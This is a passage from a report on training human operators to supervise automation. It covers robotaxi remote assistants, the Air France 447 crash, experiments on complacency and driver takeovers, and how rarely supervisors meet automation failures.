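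Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes, and Tesla's do about seven and a half hours of active work. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is for people watching a display where little happens, so it doesn't apply directly to people who answer requests. It is more relevant when requests are rare, because an assistant may then have to pay full attention after a long wait. Still, Aurora expects its specialists to concentrate for much longer than May Mobility does, and neither company's letter includes data on errors late in a shift to support its choice.

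In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audit its programme. The auditors spent several days at one site and confirmed that Waymo followed a best practice for remote assistance published in 2023 by AVSC, the industry group that also advises on test drivers. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit. An audit of this kind can show that a training programme exists and that staff follow it, but not how often assistants misread a school bus.

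### Seventy assistants and three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had a fleet of about 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, including the Event Response Team. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the assistants as "overseeing" the fleet, which overstates their role, because they see a car only when it sends a request for help.

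The number of trips gives a better idea of the workload. Waymo provided over 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. An assistant would handle three or four requests an hour if one trip in ten needed a human answer, and more than one a minute if every trip needed two. Waymo has chosen not to disclose the true rate, which would be higher than average at busy times.

The worst peaks in requests to assistants come when many cars meet the same problem at once. In December 2025, a large power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Waymo later explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed and some answers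 came late. In its letter to Markey two months later, Waymo did not say how many requests each assistant had faced or how long the cars had waited.

Faster or better-trained assistants would have shortened the queue only a little. Spare staff, fewer cars on the road or software that sends fewer requests would help more. Zoox says that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Training can play a smaller part by having assistants rehearse a flood of near-identical requests. The danger is that, after giving the same answer for 49 dark junctions, they give it again for the fiftieth even though a fire engine is approaching.

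### What the companies withheld

None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles need help. Waymo argued that the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering, and that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. May Mobility said that companies count differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrets, and Aurora offered a private briefing. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. Those are shares of an undisclosed total, so they don't show whether its cars need help less often.

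Markey's office thinks the refusals hide how autonomous the cars are. The numbers also matter for training, because an assistant who answers a school bus prompt every day gets constant practice, while one who sees it twice a year will need refresher sessions. Outsiders can't judge whether recertification every six months is frequent enough without knowing how often assistants typically get these prompts.

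Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla did not address the question. Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the trucks. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, which would mention any such role, and Nuro said it had no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million miles. None of the replies describes a case that another company could learn from, and the Austin error became public through a federal investigation.

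### What the law requires

Markey's report found no US federal standards for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was drafting a bill on assistants' qualifications and location, connection delays, and reporting, and that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry. Individual approvals can fill part of the gap. For example, Zoox operates under an NHTSA exemption that allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

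Section 227.38(f) of California's regulations required companies testing driverless cars to maintain a training programme for remote operators and to certify that each operator had completed enough training to do the job safely. Each company decided what was enough, much as a trading firm does under RTS 6. Zoox says in its letter that its course meets this requirement. It was referring to the older rules, since it wrote the letter eight weeks before California approved new ones in April 2026.

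Germany regulates the people who assist vehicles remotely more closely. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off from a distance and approve manoeuvres it proposes. A 2022 ordinance required the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a similar technical qualification. That would help someone understand a fault message, but it has little to do with noticing a stop arm in a camera image. Remote driving falls under a separate ordinance, in force since December 2025, which treats the person at the remote controls as the vehicle's driver.

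Under the version of Japan's Road Traffic Act in force since April 2023, a company that runs a driverless service must appoint someone to supervise it and must train the staff involved. This approach is closer to California's than to Germany's. It lets companies fit the training to their service, but it relies on the authorities to notice when that training is inadequate.

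## Air France 447 and training for the loss of the autopilot

Airline pilots must fly by hand when the autopilot disconnects, unlike a robotaxi's remote assistants, who never have to steer. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot disconnected on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The aircraft stalled and hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

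The main account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents to improve safety without assigning blame. Its investigators found that what the pilots had practised had little in common with what they faced that night.

### From blocked sensors to a stall

Shortly after 2 a.m. the captain left the cockpit to rest, as is normal on long flights, and two co-pilots took over. The co-pilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flight hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. His colleague, who monitored the flight, had more than twice as many hours. They were crossing a belt of storms near the equator, and the co-pilot at the controls had said several times that he wanted to climb above the cloud.

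At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that supply the pressure readings for measuring airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and the autothrust, which adjusts engine power, disconnected. The flight controls switched to "alternate law", a backup mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall.

The aircraft began to roll. The co-pilot took the controls, overcorrected from side to side and pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees to 11. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed display was working again after 29 seconds.

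A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The co-pilot at the controls selected full power but kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it started to fall.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. At almost the same moment, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speeds had fallen so low that the system treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose, which silenced the warning, and none of the three pilots recognised the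 stall.

Airbus and Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but nobody in the crew called for it. The procedure is to switch off the automatic systems and set the nose angle and engine power to values from a table, which keep the aircraft level without a speed reading. Even in alternate law, the aircraft would have held its height with almost no forward or backward movement of the stick, so the pilot mainly had to make small corrections to keep the wings level.

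### What the pilots had practised

All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 15 months before the accident, and the co-pilot at the controls had done it four months before. Their training records alone would have shown nothing missing. But the exercise differed from the accident in almost every respect that could help a pilot recognise the problem.

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
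|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet, at night |
| Flight controls | Normal law | Alternate law |
| Alarms | None | Several, with a rapid series of messages |
| Pilots' expectations | Briefed on the problem beforehand | Taken by surprise |

Air France and Airbus had chosen a low-altitude exercise because they considered a failure of the airspeed readings most dangerous near the ground. The BEA accepted that no airline could rehearse every way these readings can fail, but it thought that practising the emergency procedure near the ground might have led crews to believe the procedure was only for avoiding terrain. The crew of flight 447 noticed that they had lost their speed readings but did not connect this with the procedure.

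The two co-pilots' stall training had similar gaps. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they first qualified on the smaller A320. Those sessions simulated flight at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew the stall warning was coming. At cruising height, the wing's normal angle is much closer to the angle that triggers the warning. The investigators also found that pilots had no manual flying practice at high altitude.

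Air France's aeronautical manual had 38 pages on the theory of high-altitude flight, with real examples. The BEA took the steep climb as a likely sign that the crew had not absorbed this theory, which supports Bainbridge's doubts about teaching theory without practical exercises. An hour in a simulator, pulling the nose up at 35,000 feet and watching the speed fall, would probably have helped the pilots more than extra pages.

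The airline also had no specific training for two co-pilots flying without their captain. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced co-pilot in charge, but after the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced one took the lead without either of them acknowledging it. Neither explained what he was trying to do. At one point the monitoring pilot took the controls, and the other took them back almost immediately without saying so. Exercises for pairs of co-pilots could have taught them to settle who was in command.

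### Surprise, displays and alarms

The investigators attributed the co-pilot's first, excessive pull on the stick partly to surprise, made worse by the lack of high-altitude practice. They could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll, trying to make the climb he had wanted earlier, or too overloaded to make sense of what was happening.

He may also have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. The message screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum, and he could have mistaken the shaking from the approaching stall for the effect of high speed. About 50 seconds after the continuous stall warning began, he said he had the impression of going too fast, and reduced engine power to idle.

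The computers had detected a fault in the speed measurements, but no message on the screen identified it. The crew saw only a changing list of its effects, such as the loss of the autopilot and autothrust. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The stall warning had no dedicated visual signal, because the speed display could not show the stall limit without valid data.

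The flight director, which displays crossbars showing the pilot how to steer, may have encouraged the co-pilot to raise the nose. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, then came back on their own, which made them look trustworthy. When the stall warning began, they indicated a climb. The unreliable-airspeed procedure tells pilots to switch the flight director off because it can mislead them in this way, but the crew never started the procedure and so kept the misleading display.

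A better-trained pilot would still have faced these problems. The investigators looked at 17 similar incidents to see whether another crew would have behaved the same way. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse, rarely used the procedure and often thought the stall warning was wrong. This suggests weaknesses in training and design as well as in this crew. But some of the other crews put nose angle and power first, so the prolonged climb on flight 447 was not inevitable.

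Air France already knew about the problem with the probes. Its pilots had reported nine episodes of unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009, and seven of the reports mentioned a stall warning. In April 2009 the airline decided to replace the probes on its long-haul Airbuses. The first batch arrived six days before the crash, but the aircraft flying as flight 447 still had the old type.

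Airbus, Air France and the authorities had considered the risk under control partly because a procedure existed. They did not notice from the incidents that crews were failing to use it, and Air France's recurrent training programme continued to use the low-altitude exercise. After each incident, an airline can ask which procedure the crew chose and why, then change the simulator exercise to match.

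### Which manual skills fade

Casner and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, found that control skills last better than the thinking that manual flight requires, although Flight 447 might suggest that pilots who rely on automation forget how to handle an aircraft. The researchers tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Over about five hours, each pilot flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with different amounts of automation. An experienced co-pilot carried out routine tasks on request but could not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

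Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised with both the autopilot and flight director off, yet during arrivals they strayed off course only once in 48 assignments without either. They sometimes had more trouble with partial automation. During abandoned landings, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but in only two of 32 without those aids. They may have missed it more often with the aids on because the pace was hurried or because they poorly understood how the automatic throttle behaves without the autopilot.

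When the pilots had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight management computer, only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Most could still tune and follow the radio beacons, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this is "flat-out intellectual work".

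The researchers also secretly disabled the warning messages and then made instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged, 12 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height, even though other altimeters were correct. In the test most like flight 447, every airspeed display showed a false speed. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half of the pilots got at least four stall warnings, and one got 13.

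The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings during recurrent training did no better than the others in any of the failures. The researchers suggested that airlines might be drilling pilots on a few familiar failures without teaching them how to approach an unfamiliar one.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the sessions also had more trouble with the airspeed failure. The correlation between mind-wandering and the number of stall warnings was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers suspected that these pilots may follow the flight less closely at work and so lose their skill at diagnosis. But with only 16 pilots and no earlier test for comparison, the researchers cannot rule out that these pilots had always been weaker at it. The pilots probably also did worse than a real crew would have, because their co-pilot stayed silent.

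The study suggests that occasional manual flying may be enough to preserve control skills that pilots once learned well, provided they also turn off the flight director. If they simply follow its crossbars, they get little practice in reading the instruments themselves. Navigation and fault diagnosis need more frequent practice, some of which pilots could do on an ordinary computer-based simulator.

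This evidence does not show that the co-pilot of flight 447 would have been safe at high altitude if he had kept up his hand-flying. Casner and colleagues tested skills that pilots had learned thoroughly and used at lower heights. The Air France crew had barely practised manual control at 35,000 feet, so they had little skill for a refresher course to restore.

### Training for upsets and surprise

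An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as a stall or a very steep bank. Upset prevention and recovery training teaches pilots to recognise a developing upset and regain control. Investigators had recommended parts of this training long before the crash of flight 447. After a DC-8 crash in 1996, they called for pilots to practise stall recovery in simulators that represented stalls better. After the crashes of a Pinnacle Airlines jet in 2004 and a West Caribbean airliner in 2005, they asked for training in high-altitude stalls.

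Regulators have since required much of this training. The US rules followed the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop in February 2009, in which the captain also responded wrongly to a stall warning. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in full stalls, recovery from upsets and manual flight without reliable airspeed. European airlines have had to provide upset training since 2016. Since December 2019, new airline pilots in the EU have also needed a course that includes at least three hours in a real aeroplane, where they feel forces that a simulator cannot fully reproduce.

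In 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on everyday flights when conditions were suitable. Crews still normally leave the autopilot on at cruising height, despite that alert and the later *Flightpath Management* guidance, so pilots practise high-altitude handling mainly in simulators.

Practising an expected stall may not fully prepare pilots for one that surprises them. In *The effectiveness of airline pilot training for abnormal events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they already had to practise regularly. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergencies came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had learned what to do once told which emergency to expect, but had less practice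 in working out which emergency they were in.

Varied, unpredictable training appears to help pilots handle surprise. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had two small groups of pilots practise control problems in a simulator. One group practised them in a predictable way, while the other faced varied problems without knowing what was coming. The second group did better in a later test that surprised both groups. This is direct evidence for training with unannounced failures, but it comes from one small simulator trial. It does not show how long the benefit lasts or whether it would persist in the fear and noise of a real emergency.

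Accident figures are unlikely to show soon whether the training works, because fatal stalls in airliners are rare and airlines have changed their probes, displays and procedures as well as their training. A more practical measure would be how crews handle a failure that the course did not include, in an unannounced simulator test several months later. A scenario won't stay secret for long if every crew gets the same one, so instructors need a large set that they keep changing.

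### The appeal court's ruling

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, 2026, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*). A lower court had acquitted them in April 2023 but recognised their civil liability (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*).

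The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. She added that the companies could have avoided the crash if each had fully grasped how serious the failure was. The BEA investigators made a similar point about the incident reports, though unlike the court, they were not deciding criminal responsibility.

Training was central to the case against the companies. Prosecutors argued that Air France had not trained its crews adequately and that Airbus had not told airlines enough about how pilots should handle the failure, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026). Lawyers for the families argued that the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude. The convictions alone do not show how much weight the judges gave these arguments. Both companies said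 they would appeal to France's highest court, and Airbus has consistently blamed the crew.

### What carries over to cars and drones

Airlines select their pilots, test them in simulators every year and put at least two in the cockpit. Owners of partly automated cars may have had no instruction beyond the manual, and nobody can call them in for an unannounced test. The methods used with pilots are therefore much better suited to safety operators, remote drivers and drone pilots, whose employers control their training, than to private motorists.

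The other large difference is the time available to respond. The crew of flight 447 had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and for most of that time lowering the nose would have prevented the stall. In the Uber crash, the safety operator would have had less than two seconds to start braking after the car came out of the bend. Pilots can learn to stabilise the aircraft before diagnosing the fault, but a driver may have time only to control the vehicle. This is why experiments on driver takeovers measure reactions in seconds.

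That first step also differs between machines. An airliner in level cruise needs only gentle corrections, so pilots are trained to avoid large control movements when the autopilot suddenly disconnects. A car heading for an obstacle needs hard braking or steering. Many small drones can hover while the pilot thinks, but a fixed-wing drone can stall much as an A330 can. Its pilot is on the ground and cannot feel the shaking that precedes a stall, so they depend even more on the display.

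Two lessons apply to all of these jobs. First, exercises should reproduce the conditions in which the automation is likely to fail, including false alarms and missing data, and trainees should not know in advance which failure is coming. Second, a second person helps only if both people know who is in control and how to challenge each other. The monitoring pilot on flight 447 saw the climb and asked for a descent, but then went back to looking for the fault while the nose was still too high.

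## Experiments on training people to supervise automation

Experiments give better evidence than accident reports of whether practice changes the outcome of a failure, because researchers can train only one group and then expose both to the same failure. An accident report can show that an operator never practised something, but not that practice would have changed the outcome. Some experiments have tested whether people can learn to check an automated adviser before trusting it. Others have tested whether drivers can learn to look around before taking over from the automation.

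### Warning trainees or letting the aid fail

In the 2000s, researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran two experiments on complacency, each with 24 participants. The participants supervised a simulated process while an automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. In both experiments, one group only heard that the aid could fail, while the other also saw it fail during practice.

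In the first experiment, the aid's failures were wrong diagnoses. The researchers measured complacency by how much information people looked up to verify the aid's advice. In the later test, trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning. People who followed wrong advice tended to be those who checked least, although some people who checked too little avoided the error.

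The second experiment used a different failure, in which the aid missed a fault and gave no alarm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), recruited 24 engineering students who had never used the simulation, and excluded one who ignored the instructions. The students looked after a spacecraft's life-support system, which kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, the aid normally raised an alarm, identified the fault and listed steps for dealing with it, which the student then carried out.

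Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so checking took effort and left a record of clicks. They also had to note a reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable moments.

On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second day, they practised with the aid for an hour. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For one group, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure the students knew.

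The test followed on the same day, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Heard a warning | Heard a warning and saw missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
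| Failed to notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked after an alarm | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Most of the first group failed to notice when the aid missed a fault, even though they had heard an hour or two earlier that it could. The percentages for the first missed fault are consistent with eight people out of ten and two out of 11, which leaves two of the 23 students unaccounted for. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because the groups were small.

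By the second missed fault, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the warned group had learned from the first one what the others had already learned in practice. The first missed fault did no harm in the simulation, but at work it could cause an accident.

Practice with missed faults did not make students more careful about diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues noted that in the first experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses had made people check diagnoses more carefully but had not made them look around more while the aid gave no alert. People seem to learn which part of a system to distrust and go on trusting the rest. That is reasonable if the rest works, but it means a course has to include a failure of each function that can fail. For example, traders who have practised with missing alerts may still accept a false price on the screen.

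During the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings, against 49 per cent for those who later followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it did so right after looking at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Telling these students to check more would not have helped, because they needed practice in diagnosis.

### How far practice can prevent complacency

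*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Automation bias also affects teams, so adding a second person does not fully solve it.

Manzey also worked on the Berlin experiments, and their findings conflict less with the review's than they seem to. "Simple practice" with a reliable system mostly teaches people that the system is reliable. The review's conclusion about complacency therefore does not rule out the Berlin method, which lets trainees see the system fail.

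The conclusion about automation bias is harder to reconcile with the missed-fault results, because automation bias includes failing to act when the aid gives no alert. The Berlin students who had seen missed faults made far fewer of these errors when the aid first failed after training. The training did not fully prevent the errors, though, since two of the 11 students still missed the fault. The safest reading is that exposure to failures can reduce the errors it targets, at least for the rest of the day, but that a system still needs protection against errors by people for whom the training does not work.

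Extra checking also takes time that people may need for other work. The students who had seen missed faults looked up about a third more readings. Bahner and colleagues reported no results for the two side tasks, so it is unclear whether the extra checking made the students worse at them.

### What drivers learn from a week of takeovers

Training for drivers depends on how much the car does. On SAE International's scale from 0 to 5, a level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road continuously. In conditions its maker specifies, a level 3 car also monitors the road, so the driver can read or use a phone but must take over when the car signals.

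Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) developed a lesson for level 3 drivers in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, a University of Nottingham report for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity. They wanted to address a problem seen in an earlier Nottingham study, in which people used a simulated level 3 car for their daily commute for a week. Their steering and speed were unsteady in the first ten seconds after they took over. About half had to look down to check that their feet were on the right pedals, according to ITS International, a trade magazine.

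The drivers handled the car better as the week went on. On the fourth day the researchers gave them an emergency handover in severe weather, and they kept the car straight, possibly because the danger made them unusually alert. But each day they put less effort into finding out what was happening around them, and carried on longer with whatever else they were doing.

These drivers had no separate lesson, so the study shows the effect of repetition alone. They got better at controlling the car but worse at looking, which fits the review's point about simple practice. A company that measured only how smoothly its trainees steered after a handover would have concluded that they were getting safer.

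Before designing the lesson, the researchers interviewed ten experienced drivers and driving instructors. None could name a new skill that an automated car would require, and one compared using one to driving "half a car". Most thought ordinary driver training would be enough.

### The CHAT routine

The Nottingham lesson teaches a routine called CHAT, short for check, assess and take over. The driver works through the steps in order when the car issues a takeover request, much like the "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" routine that British learners memorise.

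Drivers first check that they are ready to drive. They may have to move the seat forward or put away a laptop. They then check for hazards, look in all the mirrors and check the blind spot, the area beside the car that the mirrors don't show.

They then use what they have seen to judge the car's position and speed, the road ahead and what the surrounding vehicles are likely to do, and they decide how to act. For example, a driver who has to leave at the next exit needs to know whether there is a gap in the lane beside them before they take over the steering.

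In the routine, drivers work out the traffic before they take over the wheel and pedals. The order matters because someone who grabs the wheel first has to steer and work out the traffic at the same time.

The lesson was a 15-minute narrated slideshow. The first half explained what a level 3 car can and cannot do, and that the driver remains responsible throughout. The second half introduced CHAT and showed a takeover as seen from above. Trainees had to pick out the vehicles that mattered to the driver. The narrator then went through the answers, which included a vehicle in the blind spot.

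### Results of the CHAT trial

The researchers gave the lesson to about half of 24 drivers. The rest spent 15 minutes reading a manual for the simulated car, based on Tesla's manual for a level 2 car. Both groups then had a practice drive, so the trial compared two kinds of lesson rather than a lesson with simulator practice.

The main drive lasted about 20 minutes. Participants drove from a simulated home to a dual carriageway, where they switched the automation on and could do any activity they had brought with them. After about ten minutes, the car gave them a minute's notice to take over, during which another car drove up close behind them. They then had to change lanes and leave at the next exit.

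| Average per driver, except where stated | CHAT lesson | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during the automated drive and handover | 47 | 16.8 |
| Time from the alert to the first look at the road | 7.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| Further time before putting the other activity aside | 1.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Drivers who noticed the car close behind | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Time spent preparing to change lanes | 4.3 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

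The result for the car behind is the most persuasive, because noticing the car means that people took in what they saw in their mirrors. A rise in mirror checks shows mainly that they followed the lesson, which told them to use their mirrors.

The difference in reaction times is harder to interpret. Drivers in the manual group needed over half a minute to put their phones or books away, but that left them nearly 30 seconds before they had to drive. A slow start may do no harm with a minute's notice but could be dangerous with much less, although people who knew they had less time would probably also look up sooner.

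Shaw and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups drove after taking over. They suspected the handover was too ordinary to reveal one, and noted that the lesson had taught no car-handling skills. Participants also came only once, whereas drivers in the earlier study had improved over several days. The trial therefore supports CHAT as a way to make drivers look around, which could plausibly prevent a crash during a lane change, but does not show that they drive more safely.

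The drivers who used CHAT also felt under more time pressure. After the drive, the manual group trusted the automation more than before and was keener to use it, while the CHAT group's ratings stayed the same. Nothing had gone wrong with the car, and that one trip was enough to raise the trust of people who had read a document full of warnings, much as the Berlin students' warning lost its effect after an hour of correct diagnoses.

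The two lessons differed in form as well as content. One group listened to an actor and answered questions about a picture, while the other read a printed document alone. Part of the benefit may have come from the livelier format. A trial that put the CHAT routine into a printed manual could measure how much.

The CHAT routine suits a planned handover best. A driver can complete its eight checks and judgements in a minute, but not in the two seconds that the safety operator had in the Tempe crash. A driver who faces an immediate hazard has to brake or steer first, so a course that teaches CHAT should also teach when to skip it. The trial did not include an immediate hazard.

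### What to tell drivers

*What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) applies the lessons of airline training to partly automated cars. It proposes a minimum syllabus for drivers that covers the automation, the driver's own limits and how the job of driving changes. Casner also led the study of airline pilots' manual skills.

In the first part, drivers learn what each function does, how it switches on and off, and how to tell whether it is active. A function's name is a poor guide to what it does, since a "lane-keeping" system may steer the car, push it back when it drifts out of the lane or only sound a warning. Drivers also learn where the sensors are and what can block them, since mud from a single puddle can disable the radar that keeps the car at a safe distance from the one in front. They also learn that even the system's engineers don't know all the ways it can fail.

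The second part teaches people that their attention drops after about 15 to 20 minutes of watching, and sooner if they are tired. They tend to rely on alerts instead of looking, and to overestimate how quickly they could step in.

In the third part, drivers decide in advance when they will use the automation. Casner and Hutchins advise against using it when drowsy, because it gives a tired driver even less to do. Many people would switch it on then, because the car steers more reliably than they do. Casner and Hutchins also recommend a fixed place to rest the hands and feet. In one study they cite, drivers using the automation moved their feet away from the brake pedal, and sometimes underneath it.

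The proposal addresses gaps in drivers' knowledge. In surveys it cites, about a fifth of drivers did not know whether their own car had certain functions, and 70 per cent believed that they could already buy a fully self-driving car. But the proposal is a list of things to tell people, and nobody tested it as a course. One item, that the car "cannot drive itself, for any length of time", is right for level 2 but would confuse the driver of a level 3 car, who is allowed to stop watching the road.

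The main evidence for the syllabus comes from airline history. The crash rate of US airlines had stopped falling by the late 1960s and stayed level as airlines installed warning systems and advanced autopilots. It fell again in the late 1990s, when airlines were teaching crews how people and automation work together. Casner and Hutchins argue that cockpits, regulations and the supply of pilots changed little in those years. The timing supports the case for training, but an industry-wide fall in crashes can have several causes. Motorists also would not get the yearly simulator sessions that airline pilots do.

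Casner and Hutchins concede that reminding drivers of the limits of their attention has had little success. They also cite research in which teenagers who took driving courses crashed as often as those who didn't. They reply that most teenage crashes came from aggression or alcohol, which more driving practice doesn't fix, whereas a learner needs little time with an automated car to see it do something unexpected. They suggest guided lessons, possibly in a simulator. The Berlin results support these lessons over the list of facts, because students who saw the aid fail did better than those who were only told that it could.

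Casner and Hutchins cite two experiments, published in 2016 and 2018, in which even very simple introductory advice had lasting effects on how people perceived and used automation. Using a system more cautiously is useful, but it does not amount to noticing when the system fails.

### Whether drivers will take the training

AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) looked at what would persuade motorists to take a course. The foundation, a US road safety charity, first held a workshop with experts and four focus groups with owners of partly automated cars. The owners said they had learned mainly by trial and error. They wanted to learn in the car at their own pace, and rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff. Casner and Hutchins had cited an insurer's survey in which 52 per cent of drivers preferred to learn at the dealership, so drivers' answers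 may depend on how they are asked.

The researchers then asked drivers to use the partial automation in an electric Ford on a 107-mile route on real roads. They made training available without telling anyone to use it. Half of the drivers could watch a video while parked. The others got short interactive messages, which the car offered to play at set points along the route. Everyone had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

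Drivers were significantly more likely to report using the interactive messages than the video or the flip-book. Over 80 per cent of those offered the messages completed most or all of them, and most appeared to pay attention. In a survey after the drive, 66 to 74 per cent of drivers, depending on the type of training, said they would use it in a rental car.

That is encouraging, but the AAA Foundation did not test whether the training worked. Drivers also knew they were in a study, and they were in an unfamiliar car that the researchers had described as a prototype. This gave them more reason to pay attention than people commuting in their own cars have. The researchers chose a route with light traffic and played the messages only on straight stretches with no merging vehicles. A commercial version would have to find such places by itself, or it could distract drivers at a bad moment.

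The studies also differ in how closely they resemble the conditions in which operators eventually need their training:

| Study | Time between training and test | Setting | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, missed faults | None; same day | Simulator | Three in 100 minutes |
| Nottingham, week of commuting | No separate lesson; practice over a week | Simulator | One emergency handover |
| Nottingham, CHAT | None; same visit | Simulator | None; the handover was planned |
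| AAA Foundation | No test of learning | Real roads | Not part of the study |

The lack of a delay between training and testing is the most serious gap for an employer, because a course still has to work months later, when little is happening. The Nottingham researchers themselves listed retention as a question for further work. The Berlin experiment gives one small reason for optimism, since the students who had seen the aid miss faults kept up their extra checking while it handled nine faults in a row correctly. But that was little more than an hour of good performance, and an operator at work may see thousands of hours of it.

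### Why rare failures are hard to train for

Suppose an automated system misses a problem without raising an alarm once every 1,000 hours of operation on average, and an operator supervises it for 1,600 hours a year. Both figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

On average, the operator waits 1,000 hours for a failure, which is about seven and a half months of work. If failures occur at random, the chance of meeting none in *t* hours of work is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of failures per hour and e is about 2.718. In a year of 1,600 working hours, *rt* is 1,600 ÷ 1,000, or 1.6, and e^(−1.6) is about 0.2. About one operator in five would work a whole year without seeing the system fail.

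A simulator can supply failures far faster. The Berlin students met two in an hour of practice, as many as this operator would meet in 2,000 hours of work, or 15 months. The more reliable the system, the wider the gap becomes:

| Assumed failure rate | Average wait | Operators who meet none in a year | Work that supplies as many failures as one simulator hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | About 3 weeks | Almost none | 200 hours |
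| 1 in 1,000 hours | 7.5 months | 20% | 2,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | Over 6 years | 85% | 20,000 hours |

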